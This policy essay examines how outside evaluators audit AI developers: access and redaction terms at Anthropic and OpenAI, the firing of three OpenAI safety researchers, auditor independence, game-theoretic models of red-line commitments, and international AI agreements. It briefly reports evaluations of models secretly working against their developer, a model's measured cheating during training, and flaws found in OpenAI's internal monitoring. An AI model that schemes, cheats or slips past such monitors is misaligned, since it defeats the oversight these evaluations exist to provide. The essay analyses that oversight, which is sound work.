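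An evaluator's freedom to publish depends heavily on how "confidential" is defined. Reuters saw a contract that lets a developer bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. In the terms OpenAI published in 2025, confidential information included anything an evaluator discovered by using an unreleased model. With a definition that broad, a developer's right to redact is almost a veto over publishing the evaluator's findings.

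Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators have privileged access but "know that it comes at a cost". She thought the companies would keep this leverage over evaluators as long as there were no agreed standards.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its technical contact for the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, says OpenAI suspected the three of leaking information about its model designs to an outside safety researcher. Security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had used disappearing messages with the outside researcher on Signal,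 an encrypted messaging app.

OpenAI says the researchers broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026) reproduces a 9 October statement in which OpenAI's research leaders said they had found a significant breach of trust beyond what the three researchers had described publicly. The leaders said the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out", but did not specify the further breach.

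The researchers say they never shared OpenAI's confidential information with anyone outside the company, and that OpenAI never told them in writing what they were accused of mishandling. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni said OpenAI had authorised him to discuss a proposal to keep models' reasoning readable with the outside researcher, and that he had first removed company secrets from it. Wang said OpenAI had told her it was firing her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. She had asked the company to remove that access nearly a year earlier, and said she opened a sensitive message by mistake. OpenAI said it had no problem with the access itself. Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that the three believe OpenAI's stated reasons were a pretext and that it fired them for their safety advocacy.

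The outside researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, was chief scientist at Redwood Research at the time. METR had contracted him to help analyse the logs of the attack, and has since hired him. He denies leaking anything confidential to reporters.

The published evidence does not show who is right. A company must be able to dismiss people who leak its secrets, and OpenAI may have evidence that it cannot show. But the case affects evaluators whichever account is true, because they rely on employees to tell them where to look. Korbak says that former colleagues are now afraid to talk to third parties. He is not a neutral witness, since he is in a dispute with OpenAI, but some people there have probably become more careful.

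### Anthropic's terms for METR

On 15 October, a few days after Reuters reported on the negotiations, Anthropic announced much more generous terms for METR. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help criminals or competitors. Anthropic therefore gives evaluators deep access and lets them report their evidence and conclusions to the public.

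Six METR employees received company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic encouraged its staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague. Customers' data, legally privileged material and the models' design were off limits, though Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic generally tries to share design details, after an internal review, when the stakes justify it. Other METR researchers cannot see the embedded team's work, even if they have their own projects with Anthropic. This separation reduces the risk of leaks while leaving METR free to work for other companies.

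METR can publish its views on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices without approval. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted text. This gives Anthropic a reason not to redact too much, since a complaint from METR might embarrass it more than the passage itself would.

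Anthropic gives outside evaluators three tiers of access, and METR has the highest. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that evaluators in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge in public. SecureBio, a biosecurity group in the lowest tier, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after that review.

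The tiers let a company start cautiously with a new partner, which makes sense, but they also let it reward evaluators it likes. SecureBio has to get Anthropic's approval for its report and then wait for Anthropic to decide whether to promote it to a higher tier, which is an awkward position for a critic. METR's history is more encouraging, because it received the highest tier five months after publishing its finding that the conclusion of an Anthropic risk report was not adequately supported. METR did not lose access for criticizing Anthropic openly, but one case cannot show how Anthropic would treat a smaller or less respected group.

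Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to banking supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Clubic notes that Anthropic admits the comparison is imperfect. The biggest difference is that a bank does not choose its examiners and cannot dismiss them after a bad report, whereas Anthropic chose METR and no law requires it to keep METR on.

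### OpenAI's agreements of 16 November

OpenAI's four agreements followed a month later. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that OpenAI presented them as supporting its commitments under the White House Accord. Mowshowitz praised the choice of partners and was glad the assessments were happening at all, but he found it telling that the announcement did not mention Altman's stronger September promise.

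The four organisations have different jobs. Apollo Research will look for signs that models secretly work against their developer, and check whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful actions, and can set its own priorities within that run. METR has also provisionally agreed to a further test of OpenAI's monitoring. Transluce will look for gaps in the behavioural tests that OpenAI runs on models after training.

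Goodfire's role is the furthest from an independent evaluation. Its researchers will analyse what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's staff improve them, though Goodfire will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz describes this as close to contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Refusing that much money is a sign of independence, but Goodfire still has a strong reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI, which could make another offer.

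Apollo's agreement is the easiest to compare with Anthropic's terms for METR. The table is based on announcements by the companies and evaluators, and on press reports of those announcements.

| | Anthropic and METR (15 October) | OpenAI and Apollo Research (16 November) |
|---|---|---|
| Staff and duration | Six people; no end date reported | Six people for four months |
| Systems open | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessors use, except customers' data, legally privileged material and model design | Code, data, training results and saved versions of models, for agreed claims, models and periods |
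| Conversations with employees | Anthropic encourages staff to talk to METR as to a colleague | Staff whom OpenAI has approved; Apollo can suggest others |
| Approval of text | Anthropic has no veto | Apollo publishes its own conclusions |
| Grounds for redaction | Narrow categories fixed in advance | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
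| Right to describe what was withheld | METR can say whether a redaction was justified | Apollo can explain how redactions and refusals affect its conclusions |
| Payment | None, under METR's policy | OpenAI's general policy is to offer assessors money or free use of its models |

Both evaluators can publish an unfavourable conclusion, but they differ in how much evidence they can gather and show. OpenAI can withhold information on security, commercial or technical grounds, and UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI can also limit the evidence Apollo publishes for its conclusions. Readers might therefore learn that Apollo considers a safeguard weak without being able to judge whether Apollo is right.

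Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, an engineer might mention that a monitoring system was off for a weekend. If the logs for that weekend fall outside the agreed period and OpenAI declines to confirm the engineer's account, Apollo can report only that OpenAI declined a request and that this limits its conclusions. The rule reasonably protects OpenAI from rumours and mistaken recollections, but it would be fairer if Apollo were automatically entitled to see the logs whenever OpenAI refused to confirm such an account.

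Critics focused on the limits on evaluators' conversations with employees. In an NPR report carried by Boise State Public Radio, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees at all. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee without prior approval contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Korbak called Altman's September promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company now wanted to retreat from quietly.

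OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, said the assessors were getting deep access to the sensitive tools and models that matter most for checking safety claims. Assessors can also ask to speak to people not on the approved list. Four months of access to training data and unreleased models is far more than most outsiders have ever had, but it is still not the access an employee has. OpenAI could have acknowledged that difference when it announced the agreements.

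Apollo's position shows how little bargaining power evaluators have. On 29 September it argued that meaningful outside testing requires access equivalent to an employee's, and seven weeks later it accepted much less. Apollo was open about this, and *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls its right to explain the limits of its work an essential part of the agreement.

### What happened when METR and Redwood investigated OpenAI

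Nobody can yet judge how the autumn agreements work, but METR and Redwood Research had already completed an investigation of the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI. The investigation was limited from the start. The Wall Street Journal reported that people inside OpenAI disagreed over its scope, and that Mia Glaese, a vice president, was anxious to keep outsiders away from intellectual property, while Korbak worried that METR would not see enough.

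According to The Indian Express, the investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They noticed gaps in the data and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit. If they had kept to the original schedule, they would have relied on incomplete records. OpenAI deserves credit for allowing the extra days, but it could have refused.

OpenAI redacted non-public information from the report and commented on the draft, and METR and Redwood edited its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response. They said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed, stood by their findings and praised the access that OpenAI eventually gave them. But they also acknowledged that worry about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had influenced their judgement in drafting, editing and redacting the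 report.

This is the clearest evidence that dependence on access can affect what evaluators write, because it comes from the evaluators themselves. Their motive may have been unselfish, since the public might have learned less overall if a harsher report had led every company to investigate its next accident alone. But readers cannot tell which passages the evaluators softened for this reason, and the effect did not require payment or a formal veto.

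METR worked under stricter terms for its June 2026 report on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had a right to approve. OpenAI let METR publish how much the model had cheated, so a company with this right does not always use it to suppress bad news. But the arrangement leaves readers unsure whether the report omitted worse findings.

CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes another exercise, in which METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to test OpenAI's internal monitoring from 21 July to 11 August. OpenAI staff accompanied both researchers on site, and their company-issued devices never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. The evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. OpenAI said it had since fixed the flaws that affected its working safeguards, but the evaluators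 had not verified this. Apollo's right to describe its redactions improves on these terms.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 2013, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan published the results of an experiment in Gujarat, India, that tested what happens when companies in a very different industry stop hiring their own auditors. The law there already required many polluting plants to have an outside audit every year, but each plant chose and paid its auditor.

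The economists worked with the state's pollution regulator and 473 plants. They randomly selected 233 of the plants for a new system and left the others under the old one for comparison. Under the new system, they randomly assigned an auditor to each plant. A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover the cost of proper measurements. Independent technicians repeated the readings at a random sample of plants soon after the auditors' visits. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

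Under the old system, auditors reported many readings just below the legal limit. For one air pollutant, they reported about 7% of plants over the limit, while the researchers measured 59% over it. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement did not come merely from hiring more honest people.

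The plants responded by cutting their average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations compared with plants under the old system. This change is modest compared with how widely plants' readings vary, and most of it came from the worst polluters.

The experiment cannot show which part of the new system mattered most, because the plants received all the parts together. Random assignment and central payment removed the auditors' incentive to please the plants, and the repeat readings and accuracy pay gave them an incentive to report correctly. AI developers might safely go on hiring their own evaluators, with someone checking a sample of the results, if the repeat readings mattered most, but not if random assignment did.

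The result is also hard to apply to AI. A second technician can measure the same chimney a few weeks later, but two good evaluators may honestly disagree about whether a model is likely to deceive people, and nobody can pay evaluators for accuracy without knowing the right answer. The method is better suited to narrower questions that a second team could check, such as whether a company ran the tests it reported or whether its monitors covered all its internal agents. The regulator in Gujarat could also punish plants that broke the limits, whereas an honest report on an AI developer might have no consequences for the developer.

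### Who should pay for evaluation

METR does not charge AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free use of their models. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* reports that METR relies on individual donors, philanthropic organisations and public bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. In October 2024 the Audacious Project, a charitable funding programme, announced about $17 million for METR.

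Donations let an evaluator avoid taking the companies' money, but some donors fund this work because they think AI is very dangerous, and a sceptic may suspect that evaluators who depend on them will tend to find danger. Donations are also small beside the companies' budgets. Anthropic plans to spend $1 billion on evaluation capacity over five years, or nearly $17 million a month, which is about as much as METR received from the Audacious Project.

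Pooled funding would let the industry pay for evaluations without much of its current influence over evaluators. Each developer would pay into a fund in proportion to its revenue, and an independent body would hire the evaluators. In the United States, a levy, mostly on listed companies, already funds the board that oversees financial auditors. If AI developers paid 0.1% of revenue, a company with $40 billion in annual revenue would contribute $40 million a year, more than twice METR's grant. No company could then cut a particular evaluator's income, but pooled funding would achieve little if developers could still refuse access to evaluators they disliked.

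### Who should choose and dismiss the evaluator

If a regulator assigned evaluators without consulting the companies they examine, evaluators would no longer need to please a company to get their next job. The auditor in the earlier example could write a harsh report without losing future contracts. Assignment would also prevent developers from replacing a strict auditor every year, which laws like Illinois's allow.

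Random assignment, as in Gujarat, needs many qualified evaluators. AI has few qualified groups, and each has its own speciality. Randomly assigning SecureBio to examine a company's monitoring software, for example, would make no sense. A regulator would have to match evaluators to subjects, and companies would need a way to object if an evaluator had close ties to a rival.

Governments also have their own interests. A federal judge ruled in August 2026 that the administration had retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements on AI policy, so the company could reasonably worry about inspectors chosen by the same officials. It would be safer to have inspectors chosen by an independent body with a protected budget than by a minister or a president, particularly if that body had to publish its reasons for each appointment.

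Using several evaluators makes it harder for a company to benefit from one that is weak or timid. If each of three evaluators had a 20% chance of missing or softening a serious problem, and their failures were independent, all three would fail less than 1% of the time. But their failures would not be independent if all three feared losing access to the same company. This protection also requires the evaluators to examine the same thing. OpenAI has given four organisations access but assigned them largely separate subjects, so if one is too lenient, the other three may never find out.

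### Protecting evaluators and the people who talk to them

An evaluator would also be freer to criticise if the company could not end the arrangement early. A contract could, for instance, guarantee access for two years and allow termination only for a proven breach of confidentiality, with an outside arbitrator deciding disputed cases. The public would then know that a sudden departure meant something had gone wrong. A company might be stuck with an incompetent evaluator for some time, which is a good reason to begin with a short trial like Apollo's.

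Redactions need a similar safeguard. In its *Frontier Risk Report*, METR stated that, except where it noted otherwise, no company had redacted anything important to its conclusions. Readers can learn from such a statement whether a report's evidence is complete, and developers have little reason to refuse it because it reveals no secrets. A statement like this would have been useful for the July pilot at OpenAI, where the evaluators could not disclose redactions.

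Employees have the least protection of anyone involved in an evaluation. California's SB 53 shields certain safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the attorney general, federal authorities or particular people inside the company, but it does not cover reports to outside evaluators. Korbak wants companies to write clear rules for how staff may deal with auditors, which would also help companies punish real leaks. A rule might let any employee answer an evaluator's questions on the agreed subject without permission, through a channel that the company provides but does not read. Model designs and customers' data could stay off limits. The rule would give employees who followed it a defence, without protecting anyone who sent secrets through a private app.

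## Whether restraint can survive competition between companies and between states

An independent evaluator can tell the public when a company crosses a red line, but the company may cross it anyway if it would lose more by holding back. Anthropic gave competition as its main reason for dropping its pledge to pause, and other developers make similar arguments. A small worked example shows when these arguments hold and what would change the outcome.

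### Two companies and one red line

Suppose two companies have each promised not to train a model beyond a certain limit. If both keep the promise, each gets a payoff of 3, counting profit, reputation and its own share of any harm. If only one breaks it, that company wins customers and gets 4, while the other gets 1. If both break it, they split the market, sell more dangerous products and get 2 each.

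If company B keeps its commitment, company A gets 4 points by breaking its own and 3 by keeping it. If B breaks its commitment, A gets 2 by breaking its own and 1 by keeping it. A therefore gains 1 point by breaking its commitment, whatever B does. B faces the same choice, so both break their commitments and get 2 each, although they could have had 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the term to the leading AI companies. Promises alone do not help, because A would gain by breaking its word even if it were certain that B would keep its own.

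If an evaluator catches a breaker with probability d, and each breaker caught incurs a penalty F, breaking yields 4 − d × F when the rival holds and 2 − d × F when the rival breaks. Holding yields 3 or 1, as before, so it is the better choice in both cases once d × F exceeds 1. If the evaluator catches one breach in four, d is 0.25 and the penalty must exceed 4, the full payoff from breaking alone without being caught.

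Evaluation and penalties each fail without the other, because d × F is zero if either the chance of detection (d) or the fine (F) is zero. The White House Accord provides for auditors but no penalty. California can fine a company for ignoring its own safety framework, but does not require an outsider to check whether the company is following it.

The same calculation can be done in dollars. In the earlier example, a four-week wait cost a company with $40 billion in revenue about $300 million. If crossing the line saves the company that much and the evaluator catches one breach in four, the penalty must exceed $1.2 billion to deter it. The EU's maximum fine for a company of that size would be almost exactly enough, while California's $1 million would be far too small even if every breach were caught.

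Evaluators may also wrongly accuse a company that kept its commitment. If the chance of this is 5%, that company also expects to lose 0.05 × F, so the penalty must exceed 1/(0.25 − 0.05), or 5. More accurate tests would allow a lower penalty.

In a voluntary scheme nobody can impose a fine, but lost reputation can serve as F, because customers may leave and researchers may choose to work elsewhere. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic. He says those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few recruits have done so. This is a chief executive's account of his own company's influence, but it is plausible because AI companies compete fiercely for a small number of researchers.

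Reputation works as a penalty only if people hear about the breach. If an evaluator catches half of breaches but can publish only half of what it finds, the public learns of a quarter of all breaches, so d is 0.25. The penalty may also be small. According to *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), Anthropic lost some trust when it withdrew its pledge in February 2026, yet by September it was winning the AI race and had made a profit for two consecutive quarters. Nobody can say how the company would have done had it kept the pledge.

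### When a conditional promise is enough

Suppose instead that a lone breaker gets only 2.5, perhaps because customers distrust it or because an accident would hurt it badly. The other payoffs stay the same.

| What the companies do | First example | Second example |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold the line | 3 each | 3 each |
| One breaks it | 4 for the breaker, 1 for the other | 2.5 for the breaker, 1 for the other |
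| Both break it | 2 each | 2 each |

Now A does better to hold if B holds (3 versus 2.5) and to break if B breaks (2 versus 1). This is an assurance game, in which each company wants to do whatever it expects the other to do.

Let q be the probability, in A's view, that B will hold. Holding gives A an expected 3q + 1(1 − q), or 1 + 2q. Breaking gives it 2.5q + 2(1 − q), or 2 + 0.5q. Holding is better when q is above two-thirds, so a company that thinks its rival is 60% likely to hold will break the line, even though both would prefer that neither did. In this situation the companies need good evidence about each other more than they need fines. If each promises to hold as long as the other does, and an evaluator both trust confirms that they are holding, that can be enough to keep both from breaking the line.

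Even in the first example, companies may keep their commitments if they face the same choice repeatedly. Suppose each company keeps its commitment until the other breaks theirs, and then breaks its own in every later round. A company that breaks first gains 1 point once, then loses 1 point in each round that follows, because it gets 2 instead of 3. Keeping the commitment is therefore better for a company that expects more than one further round. But this works only if rivals notice a breach quickly and no company can win the race in one round. Developers who believe that AI may soon design its own successors have reason to worry about both conditions.

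It is hard to tell from developers' public statements which game they are in. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally", according to Business Standard's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress*. That would be true in both games, since a company does better to break the line if its rival is breaking it. The games differ in what a company would do once it knew that its rivals had stopped. A company that intended to cheat would also promise to stop if others did, because it would gain from persuading them to stop.

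Actions that put a company at a disadvantage are better evidence. A developer that wants mutual restraint should be willing to open its training records first, or to support a penalty that would apply to itself. How it behaves while a rival holds back would be even better evidence. When OpenAI paused some of its training in August 2026, its competitors could have sped up their own training or brought releases forward. Embedded evaluators could check the records for this. Sales figures would also help, by showing whether customers return once a delayed model is released. If they do, a company that breaks the restraint alone gains little.

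Companies may have different incentives. A leader with loyal customers might prefer mutual restraint, while a struggling rival might see the others' restraint as its best chance to catch up. One such rival can be enough to make other developers drop promises that depend on everyone keeping them, so a scheme may need penalties even if most developers would comply without them.

### A model of voluntary safety commitments

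In both examples, the companies know what they stand to gain or lose. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a race in which regulators may not know how dangerous the technology is. Two teams compete over many rounds for a large prize. A safe team pays for precautions. An unsafe team skips them and moves faster, but may suffer a disaster that wipes out its gains. Teams tend to copy whichever strategy has been more successful.

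Suppose unsafe teams move 1.5 times as fast as safe ones, as in the paper's main simulations, and the risk of disaster is p. Two unsafe teams then reach the prize 1.5 times as fast as two safe teams, but keep it only with probability 1 − p. The prize is so large that the smaller costs hardly matter, so both teams do better by both being safe if 1.5 × (1 − p) is below 1, which means p is above one-third.

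An individual team chooses safety only when the risk, p, is higher. If the prize is worth 1, a safe team gets 0.5 against another safe team and nothing against an unsafe one, which finishes first. An unsafe team gets 1.5 × (1 − p) against a safe team and 0.75 × (1 − p) against another unsafe one. If a team is equally likely to meet either kind, safety pays only when 0.5 exceeds 2.25 × (1 − p), which requires a risk above about 78%. Between 33% and 78%, teams take risks that leave them all worse off than if they had all been safe. Below 33%, risk-taking benefits everyone in the model.

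A regulator who punishes all unsafe teams can help when risk is in the middle range but may suppress useful innovation when it is low. Han and colleagues instead propose letting each pair of teams agree in advance to be safe. The agreement takes effect only if both accept. If a team breaks it, either its partner or an outside institution punishes that team by slowing it down. A team that openly refuses to sign can take risks without punishment.

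When the risk was low, teams that refused to sign came to dominate, so the scheme did not stifle innovation. In the lower part of the middle range of risk, the dominant teams signed, kept their commitments and punished teams that broke theirs. As the risk rose further, safe teams that did not sign came to dominate. The option to commit made unsafe behaviour rarer in the middle range than punishment alone did, particularly when punishment was weak. Enforcement by partners and by institutions gave similar results. But some teams signed and cheated when their partners lost a lot by punishing them.

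The scheme works in the middle range largely because the teams that sign and punish cheaters hold back only if their opponent also signs. If the opponent refuses, they take risks too, so refusing brings no head start.

The model's most important omission is harm to outsiders, since a disaster harms only the team that took the risk. At a 10% risk, two unsafe teams get on average 1.35 times (1.5 × 0.9) what two safe teams would get, so their choice is socially beneficial in the model. If a disaster also did the public harm worth ten times the value of a safe race, the expected harm would equal the value of one safe race, and the total would fall from 1.35 to 0.35. Red lines mostly address harms like these, so letting a developer opt out would let it endanger people who had no say.

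The model also leaves out the problem of detection, because a team always knows when its partner has cheated. It has 100 teams that start out equal, while frontier AI has a handful of companies, some well ahead of others. A company also has no lawful way to punish a rival by slowing its research unless a contract or statute provides one. The paper therefore supports schemes that are voluntary to join but punish members who break the rules. Most AI pledges are voluntary but have no such penalty.

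### Conditional restraint in practice

Under its framework, OpenAI may lower its safeguards if a rival is careless, but it must stay more protective than that rival. The first condition leaves the rival less to gain from carelessness, and the second should stop the two companies from lowering their safeguards in response to each other until none remain.

An exception that lets a company weaken its safeguards in response to a rival could still go wrong if the companies measure safeguards differently. Suppose each of two companies rates its own protection at 8 out of 10 and the other's at 6. Each could lower its own to 7 in good faith, treat the other's cut as a new breach and cut again. OpenAI also decides for itself whether a rival has triggered its exception. An outside evaluator with access to both companies could settle the comparison.

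In June 2026 Anthropic advocated a pause in AI development if several well-funded developers in several countries stopped under the same conditions (Fortune, 2026). *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes the company as saying "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if others verifiably did so too, which is weaker than a promise. Anthropic also said that a credible pause needs rules on what triggers it, what ends it and who judges disputes, none of which yet exist.

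The following month, employees of competing companies asked the US government to help fill this gap. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), they urged it to support work with other countries on ways to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The organisers published the statement on 28 July, and it soon had more than 1,200 signatories, according to Nolan (2026) in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The signatories included Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording.

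The letter does not ask anyone to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that many signatories wanted the option of a pause, not a pause itself. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wrote that he would like companies to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved. The signatories signed as individuals and did not bind their employers. But if governments build these mechanisms, a company that refuses to slow down will find it harder to argue that nobody could check whether its rivals had slowed down.

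Competition law is another obstacle. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes concern inside AI companies that working with competitors on safety could bring antitrust scrutiny. Felstead explains that when competitors agree to limit output, American courts normally condemn the agreement without considering the reasons for it, and a joint pause looks like such an agreement.

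He applies this to a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Under their scheme, a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities would pause work on it and notify the others, who would pause work on similar models until the danger had been dealt with. Letting each company decide for itself whether to pause would carry little legal risk, but any of them could keep working. A formal agreement would carry the most legal risk. Separate contracts with the same auditor would be easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still hold back another's product. The terms that make a pause credible, such as notification and penalties, would also help a plaintiff prove that an unlawful agreement existed.

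A court might not accept safety as a defence either. The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument from an engineers' association, which claimed that competitive bidding would endanger the public. A company that lost such a case could owe three times the damage. Han and colleagues thought that ordinary contracts could enforce safety agreements, but in the United States a contract for a joint pause might be illegal. If Congress required every developer to stop at a stated threshold, this problem would largely disappear, because developers would be obeying a law instead of making an agreement among themselves. This is one of the best arguments for a mandatory scheme, even if every developer would be willing to stop.

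In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed, as the second of three steps, that companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on "the rate of unchecked AI progress". He acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. He called regulating all American frontier companies the most effective way to pace AI, because it would cover those unwilling to cooperate. His November sequel outlined a law with speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development.

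Altman and Musk both supported the general idea in September, but Altman committed OpenAI only to the first step, embedded evaluators, and Musk's reply was three words long. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* noted that neither had endorsed the whole plan.

Critics suspect that Amodei's proposal would protect Anthropic's position. Karpf objected that the company proposing to slow the race was also the one winning it. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argued that heavy regulation would crush new companies that cannot afford to comply. Lawmakers can largely avoid that by exempting smaller firms, as California and Illinois do with their $500 million revenue threshold. Karpf's objection is harder to answer, because limiting the pace of development could keep companies in their current ranking even if everyone involved had good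 motives. Someone without a stake in that ranking should set the limits, though companies can reasonably propose them.

### Whether national rules hand the lead to foreign rivals

Opponents of national rules make the same argument about countries. If the United States holds its companies back, they say, Chinese developers will overtake them and the world will get more dangerous AI from a less accountable government. Anthropic argued along these lines in an essay on how the AI race might look in 2028, insisting that democracies must lead in AI and warning against making it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump rejected Amodei's slowdown on the ground that "whoever wins AI wins".

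The strength of this argument depends on what a law requires. Suppose American companies are eight months ahead and must spend a month testing each model before release. Customers would get each model a month later, but research could continue during the tests, so the research lead need not shrink. If a speed limit instead cut American progress to 80% of the Chinese pace, the lead would shrink by 0.2 months every month and disappear after 40 months. That could be worthwhile if the time made AI much safer, but not if the real lead were only two months. Alberto thinks China is too far behind for pacing to make the West lose its lead, while Axios reported fears that Chinese models were closing the gap.

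Some safety duties would help to keep a lead. Requiring a company to guard its model weights properly makes them harder to steal, and theft may be a rival's cheapest way to catch up. China also regulates its own developers. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* criticises the premise that whoever first builds human-level AI will win a lasting strategic advantage. If that premise is wrong, a country that falls behind for a while can recover.

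Fear of foreign rivals is therefore a weak reason to reject audits, incident reports or tests before release, but a much better reason not to stop training in one country alone. Stopping training requires some form of agreement with the main rival, and the chances of reaching one depend on what the red line forbids. A government that builds an AI system it cannot control endangers itself, so it might prefer to hold back if others do, as in the second example. A government that secretly develops better autonomous weapons may gain an advantage in war, which is closer to the first example.

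Either kind of agreement would need verification. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, have drafted an agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict large training runs and dangerous research. Verification is a key part of the draft because the parties do not trust each other. The audits that Brundage and colleagues designed for such cases may not be ready before late 2027.

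American controls on chip exports also make an agreement harder. Amodei wants the United States to try to coordinate with China on safety while keeping these controls. This would give American companies more room to slow down safely, but Chinese officials may see it as a way to keep their country behind. Alberto quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, as calling the proposal an attempt to "curb China's AI development". A government that believes this will see little benefit in mutual restraint, even if racing is dangerous.

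### What governments had agreed by December 2026

Leaders and ministers from 21 countries, together with the European Commission, published a joint call for tighter control of frontier AI on 22 September 2026. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain and Singapore among the signatories. They want rules requiring companies to test models before launch, and they want companies to give qualified outside experts enough access to assess the risks. They want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to consider a new international body that would verify compliance and convene states when AI crosses agreed capability thresholds.

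The September statement goes further than the Paris call that followed in November, in which developers promised outside evaluation only where appropriate. But the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India did not sign the statement. Most leading developers are American or Chinese, so the signatories' main leverage is access to their own markets, and the EU's is large enough for companies to care about.

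The United States and China have taken a smaller step together. The Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) reports that fears of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for Trump's September meeting with Xi Jinping. After the meeting, the White House announced a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed in his November essay. Reuters reported in September that the two governments had also agreed to hold a dialogue on AI. The hotline could stop one government from mistaking a runaway AI agent for a deliberate attack, though it doesn't limit either country's AI development. Regular talks might also show whether each side fears losing control of AI more than falling behind.

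Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026), published on 24 November, reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres wants countries to develop a globally inclusive framework for managing AI risks within a year. He leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to press them to meet that timetable.

Guterres had also set a 2026 deadline for starting negotiations on autonomous weapons, but governments missed it. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* reports that the week-long talks in Geneva ended with an agreement to "elaborate" on a possible accord by 2028, without a commitment to binding rules. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed opening negotiations on a set of rules. Activists accused Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language.

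The Geneva talks take place under a weapons convention whose 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. Supporters of a ban could negotiate elsewhere, as governments did with anti-personnel landmines in the 1990s. Those negotiations produced a strong treaty in 1997, but the United States, Russia and China never joined it. A red-line treaty on AI without the United States and China would cover very little of the most advanced development, although other countries might find it harder to justify crossing the same lines later.

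Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (March 2026) argued that fast progress towards global rules might become politically possible only in a crisis. The attacks of the following summer were a mild test of this argument. They led to joint statements and a hotline within months, but the leading AI powers still accepted no shared limit.

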